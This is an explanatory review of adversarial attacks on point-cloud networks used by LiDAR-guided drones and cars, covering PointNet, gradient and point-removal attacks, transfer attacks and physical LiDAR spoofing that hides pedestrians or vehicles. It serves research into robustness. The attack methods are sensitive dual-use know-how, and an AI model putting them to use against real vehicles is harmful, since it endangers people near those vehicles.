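# Adversarial robustness of learned point-cloud perception in reinforcement-learning control

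## How does a robot turn a point cloud into an action?

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D positions that a LiDAR or depth camera measures on the surfaces around it. Drones, cars and walking robots use point clouds to find obstacles and free space. In some recent systems, a neural network compresses the cloud, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, scored by a reward) turns the result into a motion command. Adversarial robustness is how well such a system keeps working when someone alters the cloud to make it fail.

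Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which label the object in a point cloud, and detectors in self-driving cars, which draw boxes around other vehicles. Few experiments test attacks on a policy that acts directly on the cloud, so it matters which kind of system a result comes from. The differences between these systems are easiest to follow starting from the sensor.

### Sensors and formats

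A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to the surface is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. This distance and the direction of the pulse together give a point in space. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that light takes on the order of nanoseconds to cover distances of metres, which makes good sensors hard to build cheaply. For a wall 10 metres away, t is about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 centimetres. Some depth cameras also time light. Others project a known pattern onto the scene and triangulate depth from where the pattern lands in a receiver's view. Both kinds depend on the surface, which can absorb the light or reflect it away from the sensor.

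The resulting cloud is awkward input for an ordinary neural network, which needs an input of fixed length in a fixed order. The order of the points carries no meaning, so N points can be listed in N! ways that all describe the same scene. The number of points also varies, from perhaps 1,000 to 100,000, and they are dense on near surfaces while most of the space is empty.

One solution is to keep the raw points and thin them to a constant number. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (Bezick, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) does this in two passes. The first removes points that lie very close together. The second, farthest point sampling, repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already picked until it has enough. Another solution is a range image, a grid that stores the measured distance in each viewing direction, which the same networks that process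 photographs can process. Voxels are small cubes that divide up the space. They preserve the 3D layout, but Gammelli and colleagues calculate that a volume of 100 by 100 by 10 metres contains 100 million 10-centimetre cubes. Many driving systems instead use vertical columns, or software that stores only the occupied cubes.

Small drones often use a coarser representation that divides the space around the robot into a fixed number of angular sectors and stores one number for each, usually the distance to the nearest point. This is a very low-resolution range image, and all three drone policies described below use a version of it.

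### PointNet and the maximum

For networks that read raw points, the standard reference is the design that Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, proposed:

f(X) = g( maxᵢ h(xᵢ) )

Here X is the cloud and xᵢ is its i-th point. The function h is a small network that separately turns each point's three coordinates into K numbers, called features (K is 1,024 in the usual version). Taking the maximum of each feature over all the points gives one vector of K numbers for the whole cloud. A second network, g, converts that vector into class scores. In a robot, the vector can go to a policy instead.

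Suppose K is 2 and the cloud has three points, with features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). Taking the maximum of each feature gives (0.7, 0.9). Reordering the points does not change this result, because h is the same for every point and the maximum does not depend on their order. The third point contributes nothing here. In general, at most K points, called the critical points, determine the output, and much of the attack literature starts from this fact.

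Operations other than the maximum also ignore the order of the points. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) presents PointNet as a close relative of DeepSets, which uses a sum instead of a maximum. The case for the maximum is empirical. On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories, Qi and colleagues got 87.1% accuracy with the maximum and 83.8% with an average. Sorting the points and feeding the sorted list to an ordinary network gave 45.0%. These results come from classifying clean, single objects, so they don't show which operation would suit a robot in a cluttered room.

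### Observations, actions, rewards and returns

For example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flying through a wood receives an observation at each step, which consists of the current point cloud in some format and measurements of the drone's own speed and tilt. The policy, in practice a neural network, maps observations to actions, which are commands sent to the flight controller. After each step, the training program computes a numerical reward, for example a small positive number for progress towards the goal and a large penalty for a crash. An observation doesn't capture the full state of the world, since a trunk hides whatever is behind it, so Bezick and colleagues let the policy depend on a history of observations.

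The return adds up the rewards of a whole flight and discounts the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. At 50 steps per second and γ = 0.99, a crash penalty of 10 that lies one second ahead lowers the present return by about 6. Training adjusts the weights of the network so as to raise the expected return. All three drones below learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that flies the current policy in simulation, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can change in one update.

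A classifier is scored on each cloud separately, but a drone flies in a closed loop, where each action changes what it senses next. A mistake about one cloud may therefore be harmless or may end the episode.

### Three ways to connect perception to control

In design (a), a detector or classifier turns sensor data into labels or object boxes, and a planner computes a path around the objects. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives typical rates for a quadrotor that works this way. Its object detectors process camera frames at about 30 Hz, its 3D map updates at about 2 Hz, its planner runs at about 10 Hz, and its flight controller runs at about 200 Hz. A LiDAR detector can be used instead of the camera-based one.

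In design (b), engineers first train an encoder (a network that compresses the cloud into a feature vector) on another task, such as classification. They then use reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes the feature vector as input. Bezick and colleagues trace this approach to early work on robot manipulation with pretrained PointNet features.

In design (c), the reward trains the encoder and the policy together. PointPatch RL, the algorithm that Bezick and colleagues build on, uses this design. Its encoder learns from the errors of a critic, a network that predicts the return, and from an auxiliary task of reconstructing hidden patches of the cloud.

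Designs (b) and (c) overlap, since one can start from a pretrained encoder and keep training it. Still, the three designs expose different things to an attacker. An attack on design (a) has an obvious intermediate target, such as removing the box around a car. In design (b), the encoder may be a public download, so the attacker can study an exact copy. The features inside design (c) have no agreed meaning outside that one robot, so damage is most naturally measured by the robot's behaviour.

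### A quadrotor that flies on LiDAR points

In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a drone system that uses design (c) and flew it outdoors. The drone carries a Livox Mid-360, a small LiDAR that covers all horizontal directions, and collects point clouds at 10 Hz. The system produces each command as follows.

1. The onboard computer discards points far from the drone and thins the rest to a spacing of 5 centimetres.
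2. It merges the most recent clouds (five in the experiments) and shifts them all into the drone's present frame of reference.
3. It divides the directions around the drone into 3,200 sectors of 4.5 degrees each and records in each sector the distance to the nearest point, with a ceiling of 10 metres.
4. A sector without points gets a number between 10 and 20. The number is higher the closer the drone is to space that the recent scans did not cover, so an empty direction and an unobserved one look different to the network.
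5. An encoder compresses the 3,200 numbers into a short feature vector. (Xu and colleagues give its length as 128, though their own list of layer widths ends in 64.)
6. A second network combines the features with the drone's velocity, attitude and height, the direction of the goal and the previous action. Its output is four numbers: the total thrust and three rates of rotation.

The drone repeats this 50 times a second. "End to end" here extends only to the thrust and rotation commands, which a conventional PX4 autopilot carries out. The policy also receives estimates of the drone's position and velocity from a conventional program that combines the same LiDAR points with inertial measurements. The points therefore reach the policy by two routes, and a false cloud could in principle disturb both.

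The encoder here uses only fully connected layers, but step 3 has a property similar to PointNet's. The nearest distance in a sector doesn't depend on the order of the points, and a single point determines it. Removing every point behind that one would not change the input.

Xu and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, running 1,024 copies of the environment at once. The reward has eight terms, including progress towards the goal, distance from the nearest obstacle, smoothness, and a penalty of 10 for a collision, which also ends the episode. To prepare the policy for a real drone, they varied the simulated thrust by 10% either way, rotation rates by 8% and air drag by 30%. They also reproduced the real LiDAR's scanning pattern and looked up the matching points on obstacle surfaces prepared in advance.

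The sector format seems to have mattered a lot. PPO struggled to learn an effective policy when the sectors were replaced with an occupancy map, a grid of 37,500 cells that are each free, occupied or unknown. The paper's hypothesis is that the difficulty came from the size of the input, which also forced the use of smaller training batches.

In simulated maps of 40 by 10 metres with large obstacles and a speed limit of 4 metres per second, the policy succeeded in around 80% of trials, while three established map-based planners with no learned policy succeeded in less than 40%. The real flights were demonstrations and have no reported success rate. Indoors, the drone flew among boxes and wires 10 millimetres thick at up to 2 metres per second, and in two highlighted trials it rose over a wire. Outdoors, it flew more than 25 metres between trees with a speed limit of 3 metres per second.

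The policy did not always avoid thin obstacles. Xu and colleagues suspect the cause is the simulated LiDAR, which is too clean. The real sensor returned many invalid readings even in front of a plain wall, and training included none of these. This is a useful baseline because the policy had trouble with ordinary sensor faults missing from its training, even without an attacker.

### Two other LiDAR policies

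To dodge moving obstacles, the drone in *Flying in Highly Dynamic Environments with End-to-end Learning Approach* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a format that keeps more history and much less geometry. The format ignores all points more than a metre above or below the drone and records the nearest distance in each of 36 horizontal directions. It then stacks 36 successive records into a 36 by 36 picture. A moving obstacle leaves a band across the picture, and an image network can learn the obstacle's speed and heading from the band's shape. The policy outputs only horizontal acceleration. In real tests, the drone dodged balls thrown at it at up to 6 metres per second. In simulation, with only ten targets per setting, it reached all ten among 10 moving and 10 static obstacles, and five among 40 moving and 30 static ones.

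Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, use an even poorer sensor, which measures 36 directions at four elevations and has a range of 4 metres. Their policy outputs a velocity, and a separate geometric controller makes the drone follow it. The novelty is in the training, which uses a safety cost as well as a reward. The cost rises as the drone comes within a set distance of an obstacle and jumps on collision. The policy has to maximise return while keeping the average cost under a limit. A multiplier on the cost grows when the average is over the limit and shrinks when it is under.

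With 300 obstacles in a field of 40 by 40 metres, the full method succeeded in 94.5% of episodes, against 60.9% for plain PPO. Most of the improvement came from the constraint, which raised success from 66.4% to 86.7% when added to an otherwise identical system. All of these results come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave robustness to sensor noise for future work. "Safe" in their title means few collisions when the LiDAR readings are correct. The safety signal is computed from those readings, so false distances during training would corrupt it along with the observation.

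None of these three papers tests its policy against an attacker.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to cause an error. Random noise is usually a much milder problem. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points of each object, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the sampling. This result is reassuring about faulty sensors, but an attacker would choose the points that most affect the output.

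An attacker targeting a classifier f looks for an altered cloud X′, close to the true cloud X, for which f(X′) is wrong. An attacker targeting a policy instead looks for one that lowers the return or causes a specific manoeuvre, such as a turn into a wall. The perturbation budget defines how close X′ must be to X, for example by limiting how far each point may move or how many points the attacker may add or remove.

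The attack budget can greatly affect how much the robot's input changes. On the quadrotor of Xu and colleagues, shifting each point by up to 5 centimetres will change most of the 3,200 sector values by about that much or less. If the attacker may instead add just one point, and places it a metre away in an empty direction, the value of that sector falls from above 10 to 1. The false point then stays in the merged cloud for about half a second, because the drone keeps its last five scans.

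A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and by how much. A claim that a system is robust means little without one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small movement of each point and give the direction in which to push it. A black-box attacker lacks that access, and usually either sends many inputs and studies the outputs or builds the attack on a substitute network and hopes it also works on the real one. To attack the quadrotor, a white-box attacker would need the weights from the onboard computer, while a black-box attacker might only be able to observe how the drone flies.

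## How are networks that read point clouds fooled?

An attacker can move, add or remove points in a cloud, but can only change the values of a photograph's pixels, which sit on a fixed grid. The results below come from classifiers that label one object at a time, apart from one study of networks that find objects in indoor scenes, and none of these networks controls a robot.

### Why the maximum matters

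PointNet keeps the largest value of each feature and discards the rest, an operation known as max pooling. Suppose a cloud has four points and the network computes two features for each:

A = (0.2, 0.9), B = (0.7, 0.1), C = (0.5, 0.5), D = (0.1, 0.3)

Pooling gives (0.7, 0.9). B supplies the first number and A the second, so A and B are the critical points. The attacker's options look like this:

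| Change to the cloud | Pooled vector |
|---|---|
| None | (0.7, 0.9) |
| Remove C and D | (0.7, 0.9) |
| Remove A | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Add a point with features (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.9) |

Removing half of this cloud's points can leave the features unchanged, but removing A alone nearly halves the second feature, and adding a single point more than doubles the first. An average would change much less. In a cloud of 1,000 points whose first feature averages 0.4, adding a point with the value 1.5 raises the average by about 0.001.

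The maximum of a set cannot fall when the set grows. Added points can therefore only raise the pooled features and removed points can only lower them, while moving a point can do either. (The usual PointNet also contains a small network that first aligns the whole cloud. With that part included, one added point can shift the features of all the others.)

Max pooling also determines which points a gradient attack moves. Write uⱼ for the pooled value of feature j and L for the loss that the attacker wants to reduce. By the chain rule,

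∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂uⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs only over the features in which point i has the largest value. C and D have no such feature, so their gradient is zero and the attack leaves them where they are. If the attack pushes A's second feature below 0.5, C takes over as the critical point for that feature and starts to receive a gradient.

### Searching with gradients

A classifier computes a score Z for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong class t, and a common loss is

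f(X′) = max( maxₖ≠ₜ Zₖ(X′) − Zₜ(X′), 0 )

If a bottle scores 5 as a bottle and 2 as a vase, and every other class scores lower, the loss for the target "vase" is 3. The loss reaches zero once no other class scores higher than "vase". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier.

The attacker also has to keep the change small. The penalty form does this by adding a distance D to the loss:

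minimise f(X′) + λ·D(X, X′)

If λ is too small, the object becomes visibly distorted, and if it is too large, the attack fails. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) tried ten values of λ for each object, halving the search range each time, and kept the smallest change that succeeded.

The alternative is to fix a budget ε and search only within it. This is projected gradient descent, which repeats one update on the displacement Δ of the points:

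Δ ← Π( Δ − η·∇f(X + Δ) )

Here η is the step size, and Π brings Δ back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. If no coordinate may change by more than 5 centimetres and a step brings one coordinate's change to 7 centimetres, Π reduces that change to 5. If the budget limits the total length of Δ, Π scales the whole displacement down to that limit.

The penalty form estimates the smallest change that fools the network, while the projected form measures how often an attack succeeds within a given budget. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas et al., 2019) imposed the same hard budget on every attack it compared, including those designed around a penalty, because success rates mean little if one attack may distort the object more than another. Both forms need the network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks. An attacker can also add points instead of moving them, by applying the same updates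 to the new points only.

### How large is a change?

Four measures appear throughout the literature. Two of them require that each altered point has a known original, so they only work for moved points. With δᵢ as the displacement of point i:

- L2: ‖Δ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ |δᵢ|² )
- L-infinity: ‖Δ‖∞ = the largest change in any coordinate of any point

The other two compare the clouds as sets. For every point y of the altered cloud X′, they find the nearest point x of the original cloud X:

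- Chamfer: the average over y of minₓ |y − x|²
- Hausdorff: the maximum over y of minₓ |y − x|

A cloud of 1,000 points, measured in metres, shows how much these can differ. In the first two rows, points move along one coordinate axis, and each moved point stays closest to its own original position.

| Change | L2 | L-infinity | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves 1 cm | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
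| One point moves 32 cm | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| 200 points disappear | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 |

L2 and Chamfer can give the same value for a slight roughening of the whole surface as for one point far from it. L-infinity and Hausdorff distinguish these two cases, but they give the same value for one stray point as for a thousand. None of the four measures detects removed points, because the remaining points have not moved. Some papers use two-sided versions, which also measure the distance from each original point to the nearest point in the altered cloud. These do detect a hole, but only weakly when the missing points had close neighbours. Papers that study removal therefore usually count points.

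Papers also define these measures differently. Xiang's team squares the Hausdorff distance, for instance, and others do not. Values from different papers therefore can't safely be compared, even when the measures share a name.

### The 2018 study

Xiang, Qi and Li attacked a PointNet that they trained on ModelNet40, the collection of computer-drawn objects from the PointNet paper. They represented each object by 1,024 points and scaled it to fit in a ball of radius 1. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes and tried to make the network classify each object as each of the nine other classes, which gives 2,250 attempts per attack.

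Attacks that moved points succeeded every time, with an average L2 displacement of 0.30. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is just under 0.01 per point, or 1% of the ball's radius.

Adding scattered points also succeeded every time. A new point can go anywhere, which makes the search space huge, so Xiang and colleagues started the new points at the object's critical points and let the optimiser shift them. Points that barely moved did not count as added. On average, the attack needed 51 points when the penalty was the Chamfer distance and 88 when it was the Hausdorff distance.

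The researchers also tried a harder version, in which the new points had to form compact clusters. They started the clusters where critical points from eight objects of the target class bunched together. Three clusters of 32 points each succeeded in 99.3% of attempts, two in 98.2% and one in 78.8%. The single cluster was also large, with an average width of 0.54 in a ball 2 wide. In another version, the clusters had to look like small airplanes, to represent drones hovering around the object. Three airplanes succeeded in 97.3% of attempts and one in 54.6%.

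The abstract's figure of more than 99% success for all targeted attacks holds for only some versions of the attack. A single compact object was clearly harder to use than points scattered over the whole shape. This matters for robots because a compact object is easier to imagine in the real world. Xiang's team did not allow attacks to remove points, reasoning that the points should still cover the object's surface.

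### Removing points

*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) scores each point by how much the correct class's output would fall without it. For each feature in which the point has the largest value, the method multiplies the gap to the second-largest value by the gradient of the correct class's output with respect to that feature. The point's score is the sum of these products.

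In the example with four points, removing A lowers the second feature by 0.4, and removing B lowers the first by 0.2. If both features matter equally to the correct class, the method removes A first. If the first feature matters three times as much as the second, B's score is 0.6 and A's is 0.4, so the method removes B first. After removing the point with the highest score, the method recomputes all the scores, because another point, such as C, may have become critical.

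This PointNet had 89.2% accuracy on ModelNet40 before the attack. The attack reduced accuracy to 78.9% by removing 40 of the 1,024 points and to 67.6% by removing 200. Removing up to 200 points at random had little effect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also moved points, which reduced accuracy to zero at a Chamfer distance of 0.06.

Zhang's team's attack with added points was much weaker than that of Xiang's team. It left accuracy at 75.1% even with 100 new points and a loose distance limit. A likely reason is that Zhang's team placed the new points at random, and a new point that isn't critical receives no gradient from the classifier. Xiang's team avoided this problem by starting the new points at the critical points.

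Another way to choose which points to remove is a saliency map, which estimates how much each point contributes to the correct label. Tianhang Zheng and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Shi, Chen and colleagues reran it alongside simpler methods in *RDPA* (2025). Removing 200 of 1,024 points using the saliency map fooled PointNet 62.9% of the time, compared with 38.5% for removing 200 points from the critical set without such a ranking. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure, 59.6%, for dropping the same proportion of points, the 400 most critical of 2,048. The attack was less effective on two other networks, at 45.9% and 37.1%.

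Removing points can do more or less damage than adding them, depending on how well the attacker places the new points. In the tests by Zhang's team, accuracy was 69.3% after removing 100 points and 75.1% after adding 100. But none of these removal attacks comes near the 100% success rate that Xiang's team achieved by adding scattered points, probably because an attacker who removes points can only lower features and can only choose among existing points.

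### Deforming the shape

Attacks that move each point separately tend to leave outliers, points that stick out from the surface. A person can see them and a simple filter can remove them. Early remedies added terms to the penalty. One term discourages points from straying from their neighbours, and another tries to preserve local curvature. A third approach lets points move only along the surface.

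Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hide in Thicket* that such terms can't fully work because each point can move independently. When the classifier is hard to fool, the optimiser moves a few points away from the rest. Their attack, HiT-ADV, instead bends whole regions in three steps.

1. It gives each point a score that combines its saliency with how much the curvature varies around it. The assumption is that people notice a dent in a flat table top sooner than one in a carved leg.
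2. It picks a set of high-scoring points as centres and assigns a shift δ to each.
3. It moves every point p of the cloud by a weighted average of these shifts, p′ = p + Σ wᵢ(p)·δᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and favour the nearest centres.

Neighbouring points have almost the same weights, so they move almost together and the surface stays smooth. The optimiser adjusts the shifts and the width of each region until the label changes.

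HiT-ADV fooled PointNet and DGCNN every time on ModelNet40 and on a second set of drawn objects. (DGCNN is a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes the links at every layer.) Lou and colleagues compared it with nine other attacks, all tuned to succeed about 96% of the time or more. HiT-ADV changed the pattern of curvature least. Its score on PointNet was 0.47, and the next lowest was 0.95, for the 2018 attack. That measure favours HiT-ADV, which uses the same quantity to choose where to bend the object. An older attack designed to keep points close to their neighbours did better on a measure of that closeness.

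Much of this work aims to make the change invisible to people, which matters less for a robot because nobody inspects the cloud before the drone reacts to it. But these networks fail even when the altered object has a smooth, plausible surface, so a robot's filter that only looks for stray points will not catch every attack.

### Attacking a network without access to it

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has the network's gradients. A black-box attacker who works on a substitute network relies on network transfer, which means that the altered cloud also fools a different network with the same task. (Whether fooling a classifier also disturbs a controller is a separate matter, called task transfer.)

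Plain gradient attacks transfer poorly between networks. Xiang and colleagues fed their altered clouds to other networks and counted any wrong label as a success. Clouds with moved points fooled DGCNN 1.9% of the time and PointNet++, a successor that applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods in stages, 3.9% of the time. The rate was only 5.5% even on a PointNet with the same design, trained from different random weights. The attack had evidently adapted to the exact weights of the network it targeted, because the optimiser searches for the smallest change that crosses that network's decision boundary. Another network has a slightly different boundary and different critical points.

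Bulkier changes carried over better. Three added clusters fooled the retrained PointNet 48.3% of the time, though PointNet++ only 8.9% and DGCNN 16.9%.

One remedy is momentum, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues borrowed from attacks on images. Instead of following the newest gradient, the attack follows a running sum:

g ← μg + ∇/‖∇‖, then X′ ← X′ − αg

Here ∇ is the current gradient, α is the step size and μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep (usually 1 in their experiments). Gradient components that keep changing sign cancel out in the sum, while consistent ones build up. The hope is that the consistent directions reflect something about the object and the erratic ones are specific to a single network.

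Point clouds made on PointNet with plain gradients reportedly lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ from 94.6% to 94.2%, while those made with momentum and the same Chamfer budget lowered it from 80.3% to 5.5%. The momentum result needs confirmation. The two starting accuracies differ, so the tests cannot have used the same objects, and later attacks built on PointNet with far more elaborate methods fool PointNet++ only about a quarter of the time.

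AdvPC, the attack of Hamdi's team, uses an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses a cloud into a short vector and rebuilds the cloud from it. Having trained on clean objects, it tends to output clean-looking objects, so it wipes out most perturbations. AdvPC requires the perturbation to survive that treatment. With F as the classifier and G as the autoencoder, it minimises

(1 − γ)·f(F(X′)) + γ·f(F(G(X′)))

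inside an L-infinity budget. The first term fools the classifier directly and the second fools it after reconstruction. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary attack, and Hamdi and colleagues chose γ = 0.25. To reduce the second term, the attack has to change something that the autoencoder treats as part of the object's shape, and other classifiers are likely to respond to such a change too. In one example, a toilet altered by AdvPC came out of the autoencoder looking like a chair.

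The table gives the percentage of clouds that the second network mislabelled under an attack with a budget of 0.18. The last column gives that network's error rate without an attack.

| Built on → tested on | Attack of Xiang and colleagues | AdvPC | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet → DGCNN | 6.8 | 22.4 | 6.3 |
| PointNet → PointNet++ | 10.4 | 27.6 | 8.5 |
| DGCNN → PointNet | 9.2 | 19.6 | 7.2 |
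| DGCNN → PointNet++ | 31.2 | 64.4 | 8.5 |

The last column matters because these success rates include objects that the network would have mislabelled anyway. In three of the four rows, the older attack had almost no effect. Averaged over all pairs of networks and a range of budgets, AdvPC transferred 24.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the older attack and 8.9% for another rival. The trade-off was a slightly lower success rate on the network it was built on, 94.8% instead of 100% for DGCNN.

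DGCNN was the best substitute network in these tests, but Zhang's team had found that clouds built on DGCNN transferred worst when the attack used momentum. The best substitute apparently depends on the attack, and there is no general rule yet.

### Faster attacks and attacks on whole scenes

RDPA, the attack from Shi and colleagues, moves only 36 of 1,024 points. It chooses them by geometry alone, giving priority to points whose 30 nearest neighbours spread far and unevenly across three perpendicular directions. A network trained beforehand, with a penalty for leaving outliers, then moves the chosen points in a single pass. The attack fooled PointNet 93.5% of the time.

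Two older attacks that move about 40 points did almost as well as RDPA on PointNet, but they took 15 and 33 seconds per cloud, while RDPA took 0.03. The LiDAR on Xu and colleagues' quadrotor delivers a new cloud every 0.1 seconds, so RDPA could in principle keep up with a live sensor. RDPA clouds made on PointNet fooled four other networks only 15.6% to 27.1% of the time, but the slower competing attack that Shi's team tested stayed below 3% on all four.

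Zhao's team used a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce plausible data by removing noise a little at a time. Their attack encodes an object from a different class as a short vector and uses this vector to guide the denoising of the point cloud being altered, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. The attack needs no gradients from the target network, and it fooled PointNet++ and two other networks 86% to 87% of the time.

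These are the highest black-box rates among the recent attacks, but Zhao and colleagues report only 70% to 73% on PointNet++ in a separate test of the penalty terms. Guidance from another class may also change an object so much that its old label no longer fits. For example, a network is hardly wrong to label a chair as a bench if the attack has made it part bench.

The same paper shows that transfer depends strongly on the amount of distortion. Plain gradient attacks with a budget of 0.32 transferred between 30% and 78% of the time, much more than in the earlier studies, but they deformed the objects heavily. Projected gradient descent produced Hausdorff distances of 0.38 to 0.48, compared with 0.07 for the diffusion attack. But when Hamdi's team raised the budget from 0.18 to 0.45, the transfer of the 2018 attack hardly changed, presumably because its penalty term keeps the distortion small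 even when the budget is large.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Liu and Hu, 2025) extends attacks from single objects to rooms. The attack targets seven networks that take a 3D scan of a room and a sentence describing an object, such as a couch, and draw a box around that object. Moving all the points in the room would destroy the spatial relations between objects, so the attack adds one ordinary-looking object instead. The attacker sees only the final box, not scores or gradients.

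1. The attack takes a scanned everyday object, shrinks it and matches its density of points to the room.
2. It finds a flat surface near the target and places the object there.
3. It adds slight random changes to the object and asks the victim for a box each time. Changes that draw the box onto the added object count in favour of their direction and the others count against it.
4. It moves the object's points in the resulting average direction and repeats the process for 50 rounds, using about 200 rooms.

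The finished object can be reused in a new room without changes. In the easier part of one benchmark, where the target is the only object of its kind, the best of the seven networks drew an acceptable box 85.8% of the time without the attack and 20.6% with it. The other six fell to between 12.6% and 19.3%. Part of the drop may come from clutter, since the object stands beside the target. The optimisation also matters, because accuracy fell further when the attack used more queries to estimate each direction. Using 100 rooms instead of 200 also made the object noticeably less effective.

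Of the attacks in this section, this one is closest to a robot's situation, since it works in a cluttered scene and needs little access. But the models it attacks answer a question about a finished scan of a motionless room.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these results rest on ModelNet40, a set of CAD models in which each object is complete, centred and alone. The points cover every side of the object, while a LiDAR at one position records only the near side. The networks don't seem to be fragile because the CAD models are clean, since RDPA succeeded slightly more often on real scans of objects (95.2%) than on the CAD models. But those scans still show one object at a time, whereas a drone in a wood gets trunks, branches and ground in a single cloud, with no labels showing which points belong to which.

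The benchmarks also test one cloud at a time, whereas robots often combine several. The quadrotor of Xu and colleagues merges its last five clouds and keeps the nearest distance in each direction. If an attacker pushes the points of a tree farther away in one cloud, the other four still contain the tree at its true distance, so the merged input barely changes as long as the drone has not moved much. A false point in front of the tree changes the input at once because it is now the nearest. On ModelNet40, moving points is the strongest attack and adding a few points is less effective, but on this drone the order could be reversed.

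Success rates also don't measure the consequences of an attack. Mistaking a chair for a stool counts as much as mistaking it for an airplane, although a robot would steer around a chair and a stool in the same way. An attack that leaves the label unchanged counts as a failure, even if it shifts the feature vector that a policy would act on.

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can edit coordinates directly. An attacker with write access to the data can easily move a thousand points by a centimetre, each in its own direction, but doing this with a laser or a piece of cardboard is very hard.

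## Which changes to a point cloud can an attacker cause in the physical world?

Each point that a LiDAR reports has the form

p = d·u

where u is the direction in which the sensor sent the pulse (the ray) and d is the measured distance. Someone who interferes with the light from outside can change d or make the return vanish, but has almost no influence on u. A digital attack on 1,000 points can choose 3,000 coordinates, while an attack through the sensor can choose at most 1,000 distances.

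The rays are also far apart. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju et al., 2023) describes the Velodyne VLP-16, a common test sensor, which has 16 lasers spread over 30 degrees vertically and takes a reading every 0.2 degrees as it turns. At 10 metres, neighbouring rays are 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 35 centimetres apart vertically. If a digital attack moves a point one centimetre sideways, the new position lies between two rays, so the sensor can't record it.

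An opaque surface stops a LiDAR pulse, so nearer surfaces hide farther ones. Driving LiDARs also tend to report only the strongest return on each ray by default. A false point therefore usually replaces a true one, unless the ray would otherwise have hit nothing, as when it points at the sky. Most digital attacks that add points don't account for this.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, designed a white-box attack on two driving detectors that respects how a LiDAR records points. They added fewer than 100 points, kept each one on its own ray and used the gradient to change only its distance. To hide an object, they put the points in the empty space above it. In simulation on recorded street scenes, this hid 95% of objects from the PointPillars detector and 50% from SECOND. Attempts to create false objects succeeded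 31% of the time on PointPillars and 72% on SECOND.

Detectors are still vulnerable under the ray constraint. Yang and colleagues suspect that hiding worked better on PointPillars because that detector divides the scene into vertical columns and runs a small PointNet in each. Points above a pedestrian share a column with the pedestrian and can displace the critical points there. But the study assumed that a laser could deliver the chosen points, and whether it can is a separate question.

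### Injected returns

An attacker can send light into a LiDAR that the sensor can't distinguish from its own echoes, creating a false surface at a distance the attacker chooses. Cao and colleagues report that earlier work produced up to 200 false points. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) report in *SLAMSpoof* that the best later result was 99% of the points within 83 degrees, or about 7,000 points.

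A LiDAR sensor is harder to attack when the robot carrying it is moving. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) lists precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor as requirements. When Nagata and colleagues attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors, they could inject points into only 8 to 10 of its LiDAR's 32 layers.

The changes an attacker can cause also depend on the sensor model. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured attacks on nine LiDARs from two generations. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the newer models largely resisted injection because they vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature.

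A camera image can reveal that a surface in the point cloud is false, though an attacker may be able to work around this. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that existing injection attacks could not disrupt detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, so they designed one whose false points agree with the camera's view. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, demonstrates an attack that deceives both sensors at once, but only in simulation.

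A detector usually needs a group of points to report a car, but a single false point can change the input to Xu and colleagues' quadrotor. Even an attacker with poor control over the shape of the false surface might therefore disturb the quadrotor, though nobody has tried this.

### Suppressed returns

Cao and colleagues made real obstacles disappear from the point cloud by injecting false returns. The false returns were stronger than the true ones, so the LiDAR kept them instead. They also appeared very close to the sensor, so the sensor or the driving software discarded them for being within its minimum distance.

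Indoors, the attack reliably removed every point across 45 degrees of a VLP-16's view from 2.5 metres away. Hiding an object often takes a much smaller angle. Using recorded street scenes, Cao's team calculated that removing all of a pedestrian's points takes about 8 degrees, and all of a vehicle's about 24. Two detectors missed the pedestrian after only 2 or 3 degrees were removed, with many of the points still present.

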